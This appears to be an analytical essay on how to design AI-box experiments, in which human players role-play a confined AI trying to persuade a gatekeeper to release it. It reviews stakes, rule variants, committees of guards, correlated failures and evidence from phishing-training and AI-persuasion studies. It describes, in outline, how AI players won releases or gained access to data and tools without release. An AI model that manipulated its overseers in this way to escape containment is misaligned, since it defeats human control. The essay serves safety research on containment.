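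People also make different choices when real money is at stake. In another study from the review, 31% of participants said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% bought one when they had to pay. People dividing money between themselves and a stranger also usually keep more when the money is real. A gatekeeper who would like to seem generous or open-minded might release a pretend AI when it costs them nothing, but hesitate if it cost thousands of dollars. These findings are probably the best experimental support for the stakes view, since they concern what people are willing to do and not how well they reason.

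Gatekeepers also have to judge arguments, and large rewards seem to help much less with that. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford rewards that were very large by local standards. The students answered questions designed to expose four common errors: ignoring background rates, being swayed by an irrelevant number, failing to see which evidence could disprove a rule, and accepting an intuitive but wrong answer. Each student first answered questions about one error for a flat fee, then questions about another for a possible bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings. The researchers chose the bonus amount for each session at random.

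The larger bonus exceeded the typical student's monthly income and had about the buying power of $2,350 in the United States, in the same range as the stakes in Yudkowsky's later games. Students offered it spent about 40% longer on the questions but did little better. The only clear improvement was on the questions with an intuitive wrong answer, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. The researchers had asked 68 economists and students with training in the field to predict the results, and the average prediction was that the large bonus would improve performance by about 25% over the small one.

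A gatekeeper with thousands of dollars at stake might therefore think harder about a misleading argument and still fail to see what is wrong with it. But unlike the Nairobi students, gatekeepers can refuse without finding the mistake. The students' answers improved only on the kind of question where it helps most to resist a first impulse, and refusing may depend on the same ability.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) comes closer to the gatekeeper's choice because its participants could always decline to answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films and offered some of them AI advice that was almost always wrong. In the experiments with stakes, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost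 by declining.

In the last experiment, participants saw the advice automatically, much as a gatekeeper sees the AI's messages whether or not they want to. Participants who saw the advice declined 1% of the time without stakes and 7% of the time with stakes. Those who had stakes but saw no advice declined 39% of the time. The money made people more likely to choose the safe option, but it didn't come close to cancelling the effect of the advice.

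Reminders may have mattered too. When the researchers mentioned the payments only at the start, stakes had no clear effect on how often people declined. When they reminded participants before every question, stakes raised the rate of declining from 2% to 8% among those who could ask for the AI's advice. The researchers had also stopped asking people how confident they were, so the reminders may not explain the whole difference. Still, a gatekeeper could easily forget about a bet agreed days earlier once the conversation starts.

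Participants in the film experiments had only 10 cents at stake on each answer, and nobody had told them the AI was trying to defeat them. Gatekeepers know they face an opponent and can decide to refuse before the conversation starts, so they should find it easier to resist, though the film experiments cannot show how much easier.

### Paying for refusals

A gatekeeper who loses money by releasing the AI has a reason to refuse no matter how good its case is, whereas a real guard might sometimes do better by letting a safe AI out.

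Suppose releasing a safe AI would do good G, and releasing a dangerous one would do harm L. If the guard thinks the AI is safe with probability p, releasing it is worthwhile when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, or equivalently when p is greater than L / (G + L). If the harm is 99 times as large as the good, the guard should release the AI only when more than 99% sure that it is safe. This standard is demanding, but enough evidence could meet it.

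In a game, the $5,000 is real, but any good or harm from releasing the AI is imaginary. A gatekeeper who cares only about real consequences should therefore refuse to release it, even if the AI player's arguments have made them completely certain that the AI is safe within the story. One participant in the discussion with Shulman concluded that games are most realistic without outside stakes, provided the gatekeeper can imagine really being in the situation.

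Shulman accepted part of this objection. When asked, he agreed that his view implied a serious gap between the game and reality, where the stakes would be very high. But he called this "something of a two-edged sword", because a real guard would have real reasons to release an AI as well as real reasons not to. Some of the reasons to release it might have nothing to do with whether it was safe. Yudkowsky's protocol rules out bribes and "a real-world gang of thugs" hired to threaten the gatekeeper. A real AI that could reach the outside world through an accomplice might try either.

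An experimenter could instead pay gatekeepers for making the right decision. A gatekeeper paid to refuse can win every time by following a simple rule, but one paid to be right has to decide when to trust their own judgement. Camerer and Hogarth describe a study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which students predicted which of their peers had won honours. The experimenters gave some of them a formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid students mostly used it and got 66% right. Students who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. A guard whose employer rewarded good decisions might likewise abandon the safe rule of never releasing the AI and rely on their own judgement, which the AI is trying to influence.

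To set up such a test, the experimenter could secretly decide before each game whether the AI in the story was safe, and arrange for the gatekeeper to lose far more by releasing a dangerous AI than they would gain by releasing a safe one. The 2002 rules would conflict with this design because they let the AI player control the facts of the story. The experimenter would have to supply some evidence that the AI player could not invent.

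## Gatekeepers who take the scenario seriously

A gatekeeper with $5,000 at stake can protect the money by ignoring the AI player's story. Some players think that defeats the purpose, and that the best gatekeeper reads what the AI writes, answers it and decides as the character would, even if that means losing the game.

One would-be AI player, arranging a match on a public forum, required the gatekeeper to act like a real guard rather than someone trying to win a role-playing game. The AI player argued that a real guard might open the box if that seemed to have better consequences than keeping it shut, but someone playing to win would disregard any consequences in the story. A volunteer who planned to read every message and keep the box shut regardless replied that nobody should appoint a gatekeeper who didn't want to win. The AI player turned the volunteer down.

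Which of them was right depends on the guard's job. If a company never intends to release its AI, it can hire a guard to say no to everything, and the volunteer would have been a fair model of that guard. But the proposal in Yudkowsky's dialogue was to confine the AI until its programmers were convinced that it was safe, so they would have to listen and judge. A gatekeeper who has decided in advance not to judge anything can show that a person is able to refuse for two hours, which nobody doubts, but shows little about how well those programmers would judge.

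Some players prefer to play without a bet, because a bet rewards flat refusal. Others reply that nobody can fully take on the gatekeeper's role, because pretend danger doesn't motivate people the way real danger does.

Critics disagree about which way the lack of real stakes distorts the result. One reader of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* pointed out that the gatekeeper knew no malign machine would get loose, and asked how the release could show what the same person would do if they feared one. That suggests games make release too easy. A reader of Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) had the opposite worry, that some arguments might work on them in reality but not in a game, where releasing the AI would do no real good or harm. Since a gatekeeper may discount pretended benefits as well as pretended harms, the lack of real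 stakes could raise or lower the release rate.

### Role-play and experiment

On 8 July 2002, in the mailing-list thread about Yudkowsky's games, Anders Sandberg proposed running the test as a role-playing scenario, with a setting that would strengthen the motive to keep the AI confined. Yudkowsky answered Hal Finney's question about the gatekeepers' motives the same day. Sandberg thought his own role-playing group might make it too easy for the AI, since at their last session they had accepted a proposal from a "posthuman" with a bad reputation.

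Yudkowsky wanted to hear the results but asked Sandberg to label them as role-playing, because the dynamics would be different. He wrote that role-players want both sides to have a fair chance, which the experiment did not require. He also suspected that they would want to let the AI escape through a Trojan horse, a gift that secretly frees it.

Sandberg disagreed about fairness. He told Yudkowsky that experienced role-players don't need winners and losers. In his current game, one player had just taken the part of Dick Cheney, then the US vice-president, whose aims were unrelated to those of the other characters. The game was interesting because of what would happen when those aims collided. Sandberg thought the same was true of the boxed AI, which people study to understand the situation, not to cheer for one side. He still wanted the AI limited to exchanging information, with the humans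 able to examine any program it gave them for years if necessary. The posthuman in his own game had no such limits, which made it "deliciously frightening" but not much use for planning.

Role-play of this kind could reveal escape routes and offers that nobody had thought of. It is less suited to estimating how often guards give way, because accepting a dangerous offer usually makes a better story, which gives role-players a reason to accept that guards don't have. Yudkowsky's protocol avoids some of this problem by making the game a contest, but it also gives the gatekeeper a character to play and lets them drop it at any time. Two gatekeepers can therefore both follow the protocol even if one decides as a guard would and the other as a contestant would.

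### Tuxedage's rules and games

Tuxedage tried to hold gatekeepers more firmly to the conversation. In January 2013, Tuxedage lost as the AI player to a gatekeeper called MixedNuts and said they would stop playing. In September, Tuxedage announced two wins, but only one was as the AI player and ended in a release. In the other, Tuxedage was the gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider, who believed that an AI could escape easily. Fjoelsvider conceded after 80 minutes because Tuxedage had persuaded the AI to stay in the box.

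By then Tuxedage disliked parts of Yudkowsky's protocol. As Tuxedage read it, a gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without considering any of them, or browse Facebook and chat with other people during the game. Tuxedage thought the one-letter replies went against the spirit of the experiment and the multitasking broke immersion, and wrote new rules that banned both. Gatekeepers still didn't have to decide in character. In the same post, Tuxedage advised them to drop out of character as a defence, and had never seen rules that forbade it.

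Tuxedage first used the new rules against SoundLogic, who had won all his previous games as gatekeeper. SoundLogic offered $20 to play and another $40 if he released the AI. Asked beforehand why he wanted to play, he said he could not imagine what sort of argument might move him and was curious how he would respond. He released the AI after about two hours and said afterwards that the experience "was quite worth $40".

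SoundLogic may have truly wanted to win, as Tuxedage insisted, but he was also paying to see what the AI player could do, and he would have seen less of it by stonewalling. Shulman, who had tried not to care about the money in his own game, was similarly curious. Curiosity makes a gatekeeper more likely to read and answer seriously, as the immersion rules require, but it is also a motive unrelated to guarding an AI.

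A reader later asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision. At first he wasn't sure, and said he would be more interested in how he felt in a week or so. After more thought, he said he didn't stand by it. He said it hadn't been purely a momentary lapse, because the state of mind had lasted quite a while, and he suggested calling it a "phase".

The release still counts even though he later changed his mind, because a real AI would need the guard to be willing only once. But his change of mind is a reason to doubt that he had weighed the case carefully in character. It also suggests that a guard who had to confirm the decision a week later might have kept the AI in. The game can't test that, because the AI player can announce that the week has passed.

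Tuxedage reported in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that the next two gatekeepers, the high bidders Alexei and an anonymous player, both refused to let the AI out. Four of Tuxedage's games as the AI player can be compared. The length of the first game comes from SoundLogic.

| Gatekeeper | Rules | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNuts | Yudkowsky's | About 6 hours | Refusal |
| SoundLogic | Tuxedage's | About 2 hours | Release |
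| Alexei | Tuxedage's, but the gatekeeper controlled the facts | 2.5 hours | Refusal |
| Anonymous | Tuxedage's | 5 hours | Refusal |

By the end of 2013 Tuxedage had reported two more releases, which brought the record as AI player to three wins and three losses.

The immersion rules did not make release as likely as Tuxedage expected. Before the games with SoundLogic, Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper, Tuxedage put the chance of winning at 95%, 90% and 85%. None of the three gatekeepers put it above 10%. One release in three games is closer to the gatekeepers' forecasts, although Tuxedage made the 90% forecast before agreeing to let Alexei control the facts.

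The two refusals were less comfortable than they appear in the table. Alexei wrote that he had come close to losing a couple of times. The anonymous gatekeeper had wanted to confirm that refusing was trivial, but came away believing the opposite and raised their estimate of the chance that a superhuman AI could get past them from 50% to more than 80%. A gatekeeper who engages seriously can learn a good deal about their own resistance from a game recorded only as a refusal.

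### Who controls the facts

A gatekeeper who stays in character has to care what is true in the story. Yudkowsky's protocol lets the AI player decide what is true there, but protects the gatekeeper by leaving them free not to care. Without that freedom, an AI player could write a backstory in which release is plainly the right choice.

Alexei noticed this problem while preparing for his game. He thought he might feel compelled to let the AI out if the story said that its makers had taken extraordinary care over safety. He and Tuxedage considered many changes to the rules, including a story in which the gatekeeper finds the AI in a desert and no competent organization has built it. The changes became unmanageable, so they settled on one amendment that let Alexei decide the facts of the story. He could declare, for example, that the AI's makers had ignored safety and that it was almost certainly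 dangerous.

The amendment helped the gatekeeper about as much as the original rule had helped the AI player, since a gatekeeper who can make anything true can always give their character a good reason to refuse. Alexei came to think that he would have lost without it. Tuxedage didn't blame the amendment, but pointed out that Alexei had to leave as soon as the allotted time was up, and suspected that he would have released the AI in a longer game. One game isn't enough to separate the effect of the amendment from that of the deadline.

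Leaving the facts open does not work either. Two forum members played another game for reputation points. The AI stayed in the box, but the gatekeeper called the session inconclusive because the decision depended on facts the players had never settled, and they halved the wager. The gatekeeper thought there was a good chance the AI would have won if the game had been real, and advised future players to agree on three things in advance: how the AI came to exist, how much it knows about its origin, and how likely the gatekeeper thinks it is to be friendly.

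A written brief along those lines, preferably by someone who isn't playing, would give the gatekeeper a definite role, but it would also replace some of the gatekeeper's own beliefs with assigned ones. If the brief puts the chance that the AI is friendly at 20%, the result shows what a person does while pretending to believe that. An experimenter who wants to know how a sceptical engineer would behave still needs to recruit one.

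Staying in character can also lead a gatekeeper to grant the AI a great deal without releasing it. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game in which the gatekeeper would break off to check with someone else in the story, then return with a clarifying question. The AI player thought this was a good strategy, and it made everything take three times as long. The AI never got out of the box, but it obtained the medical databases of 500 US hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and it got nanobots released into the atmosphere. A company that runs an AI wants some use from it, so a realistic guard might well approve requests that a contestant would reject outright.

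### A game between housemates

The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, who writes as datawitch, shared a home with the AI player, Ra. They played from separate rooms and communicated only by text. They played without money because the customary $20 meant nothing to datawitch, a well-off software engineer, and Ra could not as easily afford a sum large enough to matter. datawitch expected to win and did not prepare, but reports playing to win once the game began. After about four hours, datawitch released the AI.

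No money was at stake, so datawitch had little to lose but pride by letting the AI out. Tiredness or interest in the story might therefore explain the release better than persuasion does. datawitch described the game as exhausting, but could have won by stopping after two hours, as a gatekeeper who merely wanted it to be over presumably would have.

Gatekeepers do not reliably release the AI just because no money is at stake. In *ai box experiment are people still interested*, an AI player proposed a game under Tuxedage's rules without a bet, arguing that both sides already had enough incentive to play well. The AI player had a plan that was supposed to work against most gatekeepers, but this gatekeeper refused to release the AI.

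Friendship between the players complicates the result. Tuxedage had a policy of playing only strangers, for fear of ruining friendships, and warned gatekeepers that a friend would know more about them and arouse more empathy. datawitch acknowledged that Ra knew them well but argued that a real AI could learn as much by reading their private messages. This reasonably answers the concern about knowledge but not the one about goodwill. A guard has no particular reason to want an AI to succeed, but a gatekeeper may be glad to see a friend win, especially when nothing is at stake. Nothing in datawitch's account suggests that this happened, though datawitch might not have noticed if it had.

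Privacy matters too. datawitch said things during the game that they would not have wanted on a public forum, and thought the conversation would have gone differently if they had not expected privacy. People who live together may confide in each other more readily than a guard would in a machine whose conversations an employer could read.

Friendship can also make the AI player gentler or more careless. One commenter on datawitch's account had played a friend in about 2015 and kept the AI in "with ease". The two had unspoken norms about how to treat each other, and the commenter would not have offered the same game to strangers. Tuxedage made an exception to the policy for Alexei, an acquaintance, and expected that knowing him would make winning easy. But Tuxedage misjudged him, and Alexei knew how Tuxedage played. These three games between people who knew each other produced one release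 and two refusals, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

datawitch made a modest claim for the result. The stakes were lower than a real guard's, but the task was also much easier, since it lasted a few hours instead of every working day and the opponent was not superintelligent. datawitch did not suppose that these differences cancel out, and called the success of human AI players "at least weak evidence" that a superintelligence could do the same. That seems about right for a game between housemates. It is better evidence against datawitch's own prediction, which was that nobody of roughly equal ability could win.

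### Cues about what the test is for

Participants in an experiment also respond to what they think it is meant to show. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), Martin Orne called all the cues that convey the experimenter's hypothesis to a participant "demand characteristics". They include rumours, the wording of the invitation, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Orne thought most participants want to be "good subjects" and tend to behave in ways that confirm the hypothesis, largely without realizing it.

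Orne's team wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. They gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still tended to continue for several hours. When asked why, they said they thought it was something like an endurance test. Orne had only three or four people in each group and called the work highly informal, but the results show how much people may do because they believe an experiment requires it.

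In an AI-box experiment the cues conflict. Yudkowsky had announced that the point was to show confident gatekeepers that they were wrong, so a cooperative participant might feel that releasing the AI would make the experiment a success. But the gatekeeper's assigned task is to keep the AI in, and someone who sees the game as an endurance test will try to last the full two hours. Orne also suspected that cues have the most influence when they convey the purpose without making it obvious. Participants who are fully aware of what the experimenter expects may try hard not to go along with it. Everyone who plays an AI-box game knows what it is about, so the cues could produce extra refusals as easily as extra releases.

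The later gatekeepers had certainly heard rumours. Prior knowledge of the experiment strengthened the anonymous gatekeeper's resistance. This gatekeeper had read Tuxedage's earlier posts and thought there was a large chance they would have released the AI if they hadn't.

Tuxedage's rules also give gatekeepers cues. The ban on one-letter replies implies that a good gatekeeper considers each argument, which can easily lead gatekeepers to feel that flat refusal is unsporting. Tuxedage acknowledged that the duty to respond had helped in the game against SoundLogic. When other players discussed the rules, one objected that a gatekeeping procedure should not make things easier for the AI. Another answered that nobody would build an AI in a box and then ignore it. A third suggested requiring gatekeepers to read everything but letting them stay silent or reply that they didn't want to talk about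 it.

The third player's suggestion keeps the useful part of the rules. Gatekeepers should have to pay attention, because a game in which they never read the messages doesn't test whether the messages could persuade them. Requiring a considered answer is harder to defend, because a real guard could follow an argument closely and still decline to discuss it. Tuxedage's rules also count it as a win for the AI if the gatekeeper leaves early. Readers of *ai box experiment are people still interested* complained that the gatekeeper had to stay engaged while the AI player did not, and one said they would concede if they had to stare at a blank screen for half an hour. An AI can therefore win under these rules just because the gatekeeper ran out of patience, and including such wins in the release rate would overstate how often gatekeepers let the AI out.

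An experimenter could measure the effect of the rules by randomly assigning gatekeepers either to read and answer everything or only to read it, and comparing the release rates. Orne recommended asking participants afterwards what they thought the study was trying to show, and checking whether their answers predicted their behaviour better than the experimental conditions did. Tuxedage asked gatekeepers about their motives and forecasts, but not about what they thought the experiment was trying to show. Gatekeepers might not answer that question truthfully even if asked directly. Orne warned that participants know their results could be spoiled if they admit to guessing the purpose, and that experimenters are often glad not to hear it.

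## Trained guards and groups of guards

The gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's and Tuxedage's games were volunteers, and each decided alone. A company guarding a dangerous AI could choose among many candidates, train them to resist manipulation, hold them responsible for mistakes and require a colleague's agreement before anyone releases the AI. Some people therefore think a test should use the guards and rules the company would actually use. If volunteers release the AI and those guards would not, the volunteers' games mainly show that such volunteers are unsuitable as guards.

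### Choosing a few people carefully

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) left developers to decide who may talk to a confined artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people at most mental tasks. They thought the rules should depend on how intelligent the developers believe the AGI to be. They cited Yudkowsky's games as evidence that people are easy to manipulate, and concluded that an untrusted AI past some level of intelligence shouldn't have any two-way conversations.

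A year later, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) were more hopeful in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. Most research on human error in security concerns laypeople, or employees scattered across a large company. They argued that the problem is easier for a confined AI, because very few people need direct contact with it and its developers can screen and train each of them carefully. But those people might also face "extremely clever trickery".

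Screening for gullibility would not be enough, because an employee might release the AI on purpose for ideological reasons, and a laboratory with a working system is likely to attract spies. A gatekeeper who released the AI for ideological reasons would spoil a game as a test of persuasion, but a company can try to screen out such people. Babcock and colleagues also expected the high stakes to cause stress and therefore mistakes, so a candidate who is calm in an interview may not stay calm on duty.

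They called the existing studies of these human factors, including Yudkowsky's experiment, "informal" and noted that nobody had yet explored countermeasures. Their view that careful selection makes the problem easier is therefore reasonable but untested. It also depends on developers letting only a few people have contact with the AI, and companies that connect their systems to the internet do not limit contact in this way.

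### Committees of gatekeepers

The 2002 protocol allows only one gatekeeper, but Yudkowsky listed several variants for other people to try. In the simplest, the AI player must persuade every member of a committee, or a majority. In another, one person plays the whole committee. In a third, the gatekeeper plays someone who can free the AI but has no right to. In the most elaborate, any committee member can free the AI alone, but members have the right to do so only when they all act together. The AI may talk secretly with any member, who can then report the conversation to the others, truthfully or falsely. Yudkowsky advised setting aside much more time for such games and said he did not have that much time himself.

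Years later, a participant in an online discussion of one of Tuxedage's games proposed a poll on whether a superintelligent AI could escape if the gatekeepers were highly trained in resisting persuasion and the guards were competent and organized. Another participant replied that nobody who cared about security would call a lone gatekeeper competent. They argued that anyone who thought the AI was dangerous and persuasive would at least insist that several people be present and that many of them agree before a release, because a group of mutually suspicious people is much harder to convince than one person. Elsewhere, a would-be gatekeeper similarly complained that, faced with a real AI, they would often want to think overnight and consult other smart people, which the rules forbid.

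The critic blamed this on the proposals, not on Yudkowsky, because his experiment tested a level of security that several people had really proposed. That defence is mostly right. The speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue defends his own ability to say no, and a game with one gatekeeper tests that claim directly. However, the speaker starts with a channel to the AI's "original programmers", which might suggest a group, and the game does not test what the programmers could do together.

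A third participant doubted that a group would help, comparing extra guards to adding half an inch to a five-inch fence. The participant argued that, to a sufficiently capable AI, several people are just similar brains that influence one another, so whatever works on one should work on the rest. No game between people can settle what a superintelligence could do to a committee. Against weaker persuaders, though, how much a group helps depends largely on how similar the guards are, and the effect of similarity is easy to calculate.

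### When three guards fail together

Suppose each of three guards would release the AI in 20% of conversations. If their errors are independent, all three release it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of conversations. If they always give way in the same conversations, all three release it in 20%, and the second and third guards add no protection. The result also depends on how many guards must agree to release the AI.

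| Rule | Chance of release if errors are independent | Chance of release if errors coincide completely |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 20% |
| Two of the three must agree | 10.4% | 20% |
| Any one guard can free the AI | 48.8% | 20% |

The last row describes Yudkowsky's most elaborate variant if the guards ignore the rule that they must act together. Three people who can each open the box are more dangerous than one, unless they all make the same mistakes. A company that wants extra guards to make the box safer has to make it impossible, not just against the rules, for one guard to free the AI alone.

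Training can make guards err in the same conversations. Guards who take the same course learn the same warning signs, so they may all miss a manipulation the course left out. Suppose this happens in one conversation out of five, and each guard then releases the AI with probability 80%. In the other four, the training works well and the probability is only 5%. Each guard still releases the AI 20% of the time overall, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. But all three release it in about 10% of conversations, almost 13 times as often as independent guards would.

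Shared beliefs have a similar effect. If a company hires only people who think confining a harmless AI would be cruel, anything that convinces one guard that the AI is harmless will probably sway the others too. Screening can narrow the range of beliefs further, because every guard has passed the same interview.

A company could therefore improve every guard and still weaken the team. If training halved each guard's release rate from 20% to 10% but made all the guards err on the same occasions, three trained guards would all release the AI 10% of the time. Three untrained guards with independent errors would all do so only 0.8% of the time. If the company tested guards one at a time, the trained team would look twice as safe.

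Guards also influence each other. If the first of three guards had a 20% chance of releasing the AI, and each later guard's chance rose from 20% to 60% after the previous guard released it, all three would release it in 7.2% of cases. Specialists in human error have a standard method for handling this, which Yang and Park describe in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. It adjusts the chance of a person's failure according to the action that came before it, using five levels of dependence from zero to complete. Having guards decide before they hear what their colleagues think would reduce this influence but would not remove a blind spot they all share.

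Adding guards may also make each one less careful, since a guard who expects two colleagues to catch a mistake has less reason to look for it. Nuclear security experts have debated whether more guards improve security since the attacks of 11 September 2001, when US officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more security forces may produce less security. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, added further ways this could happen in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He warned, for example, that members of a larger force could stop believing they are valued parts of a team, and cited interviews suggesting that such problems had appeared at some US plants. But he also pointed out, as Sagan had acknowledged, that these arguments are only reasons to think carefully about the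 number of guards. More guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

### Does training help people resist deception?

Many organizations train employees to resist phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click a link or give up a password. They test the training by sending employees harmless imitations of these emails. Resisting phishing is a different task from guarding an AI, but the trials involve thousands of employees doing their normal jobs.

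In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of such tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organization randomly assigned employees to a control group or one of four kinds of training, and sent each of them one imitation phishing email a month. Employees in the control group who clicked the link saw an error page. In the other groups, people who clicked saw either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise, and each format had a generic version and a version about the email that had just fooled them.

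Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, a difference of only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. An email about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Similarly, in a test of trained gatekeepers, differences between AI players could easily hide any benefit of training.

The effect was small partly because most employees barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who received one but did not finish it. They may simply have been more conscientious, but Ho and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, because people who completed the static training did no better than those who left it unfinished.

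A company could require its guards to finish their training, but compulsory training showed no benefit in a trial at a financial technology firm. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned 12,511 employees to a lecture with a quiz, the same lecture plus interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. In the trained groups, 10.5% clicked on a later imitation phishing email, compared with 9.8% of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The firm needed most of its staff to complete training for legal reasons, so the control group had only 462 people, too few to rule out a benefit of about two percentage points, roughly what the San Diego trial found.

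In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) had earlier followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that training people after they clicked on a phishing email did not make them more resilient and could make them more susceptible.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports more encouraging results from a year of continuous training. The share of employees who fell for an imitation attack dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods but were the victims in about a quarter of the successful attacks. The study used randomized groups and adjusted for the month, but did not fully rule out other explanations for the drop. Because results vary so much from one email to another, a comparison with untrained people in the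 same month is more convincing than a decline over time.

These trials suggest that ordinary corporate training helps a little at best. They are weaker evidence of what a company could achieve with a handful of guards. Ho and colleagues did not test live instruction by a teacher who can correct each person's misunderstandings, and noted that it would have to be affordable on a large scale to be practical. The cost would hardly matter for five or ten guards. The San Diego employees also knew that their results would not affect their jobs, so the trial could not show what training does for people who face consequences for their mistakes.

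A guard's task also differs from that of an employee reading email, who is usually busy with something else and does not know that a particular message is an attack. A guard knows who is on the other side of the conversation and has only one job, which is to resist. That should make the guard's task easier. But an email is a single attempt, while an AI can adapt to the guard's answers for hours.

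### Whether screening would work better

If training changes people only slightly, a company might do better to look for people who already resist well. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 imitation phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. When the researchers separated the effect of clicking and seeing the training page from lasting differences between people, they found that the lasting differences explained most of the repeated clicking.

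This supports screening, but a candidate would have to pass more than one test. In the San Diego trial, fewer than 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and fell for the last. A guard who resists one AI player might likewise give in to another.

The phishing trials also provide some support for using groups. Lain and colleagues found that employees who reported suspicious emails helped their company detect new attacks quickly, and kept doing so over long periods. Rozema and Davis compared when the first report and the first click occurred for 17 of their emails, and the report came first for nine. An alert guard could warn colleagues before they talked to the AI. This works only if guards differ enough that one of them notices what the others miss, and if the colleagues take the warning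 seriously.

### Warnings about a persuasive AI

Two political persuasion experiments come closer to the guard's task, because participants talked with an AI that was trying to change their minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) analysed results from 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that AI systems can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by about 48%.

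That effect is proportionally much larger than that of phishing training, and it took only a paragraph of text. In one experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The conversations could be as short as three exchanges, and participants lost nothing by changing their minds about housing policy or family values.

Gatekeepers in AI-box experiments already know most of what this warning tells people, including that the AI player wants to persuade them and what the player wants them to do. The experiments that tested the warning therefore give a reason to expect gatekeepers to resist better than people who don't know that an AI is trying to persuade them. Those experiments don't show that further training would help a gatekeeper who has already been warned.

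Learning to recognize manipulation may not be enough either. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which concerns manipulation in conversations with AI, reviews research on "inoculation", which means exposing people to weakened forms of manipulation so that they can resist it later. An analysis of 33 experiments found that inoculation helped people tell reliable information from unreliable. But in five other studies, people who had practised spotting emotional manipulation got better at identifying it but not at judging what was true, unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used static material such as social media posts, whereas a guard has to respond during a conversation in which helpful and manipulative messages alternate.

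A course for guards should therefore end with a test of their decisions, because a guard who can name every trick the course taught might still release the AI.

### Testing the guards themselves

A test of volunteers cannot show whether a company's selection and training work, because the volunteers have been through neither. To test the training, a company could recruit extra suitable candidates, train a randomly chosen half of them immediately and the rest after the test, and have the same AI system try to persuade both groups. A difference in release rates would show the effect of the training. To test its screening, the company could include some of the people it would normally reject.

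The company could also measure how often its guards fail together, which matters more for a team than any individual release rate. Suppose it formed 100 teams of three and had each guard talk to the AI separately. At the 20% release rate used above, all three guards would release the AI in about one team if their errors were independent, and in about ten if they shared a weakness, as in the earlier example. The AI would have to take the same approach with all three members of a team for this test to work.

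Companies could test real guards without notice. The San Diego employees knew that imitation emails would come but not when, so they had to treat each message as possibly real. An AI-box player, however, always knows that the AI is a person in a game. A guard tested occasionally during normal work would have to decide as if the danger were real, and the employer would see the result. This would be harder to arrange than a phishing test, because the guard would have to believe that the decision could free the AI while the company made sure that it could not. If tests became too common, guards might assume that every conversation was a test and stop seeing a release as dangerous.

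The main practical obstacle is the small number of guards, which is also what makes careful selection possible. A company with six guards cannot form 100 teams, and each guard would learn from every test. The company would have to include many other people who had passed the same screening and taken the same training but had no experience doing the job.

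## Paid participants in randomised studies

A company with six guards cannot learn much by testing them, but a researcher who accepts members of the public as gatekeepers can recruit thousands through websites such as Prolific. On one view, only a study of that kind can yield a release rate, because the players in the published games selected themselves and nobody knows how many games took place. A researcher who recruits 500 gatekeepers, assigns them to conditions at random and reports what all 500 did can calculate the rate by dividing the number of releases by 500.

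Several recent studies of AI persuasion have randomly assigned paid participants to different conditions. These studies show the advantages and drawbacks of running an AI-box experiment the same way. They don't measure how often gatekeepers would release an AI, because their participants answered quiz questions, hired job candidates or gave money to charity.

### What the method gains and gives up

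Random assignment protects internal validity by spreading stubborn people, tired people and people who secretly want the AI to win across all the groups. It doesn't make the participants representative of a wider population, because that would require choosing them at random from that population. Everyone on Prolific, for example, has volunteered for paid research.

Establishing the total number of participants takes care because some always leave early. In each of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5% of participants met a persuader but never gave a final answer. In two of the four experiments, people talking with a human persuader were more likely to drop out, so the researchers recalculated the AI's lead under unfavourable assumptions about who had left, and found that it held. An AI-box experimenter would have to decide beforehand how to count a gatekeeper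 who quits after 40 minutes. Under Tuxedage's rules this would count as a win for the AI, but another experimenter might count it as a refusal.

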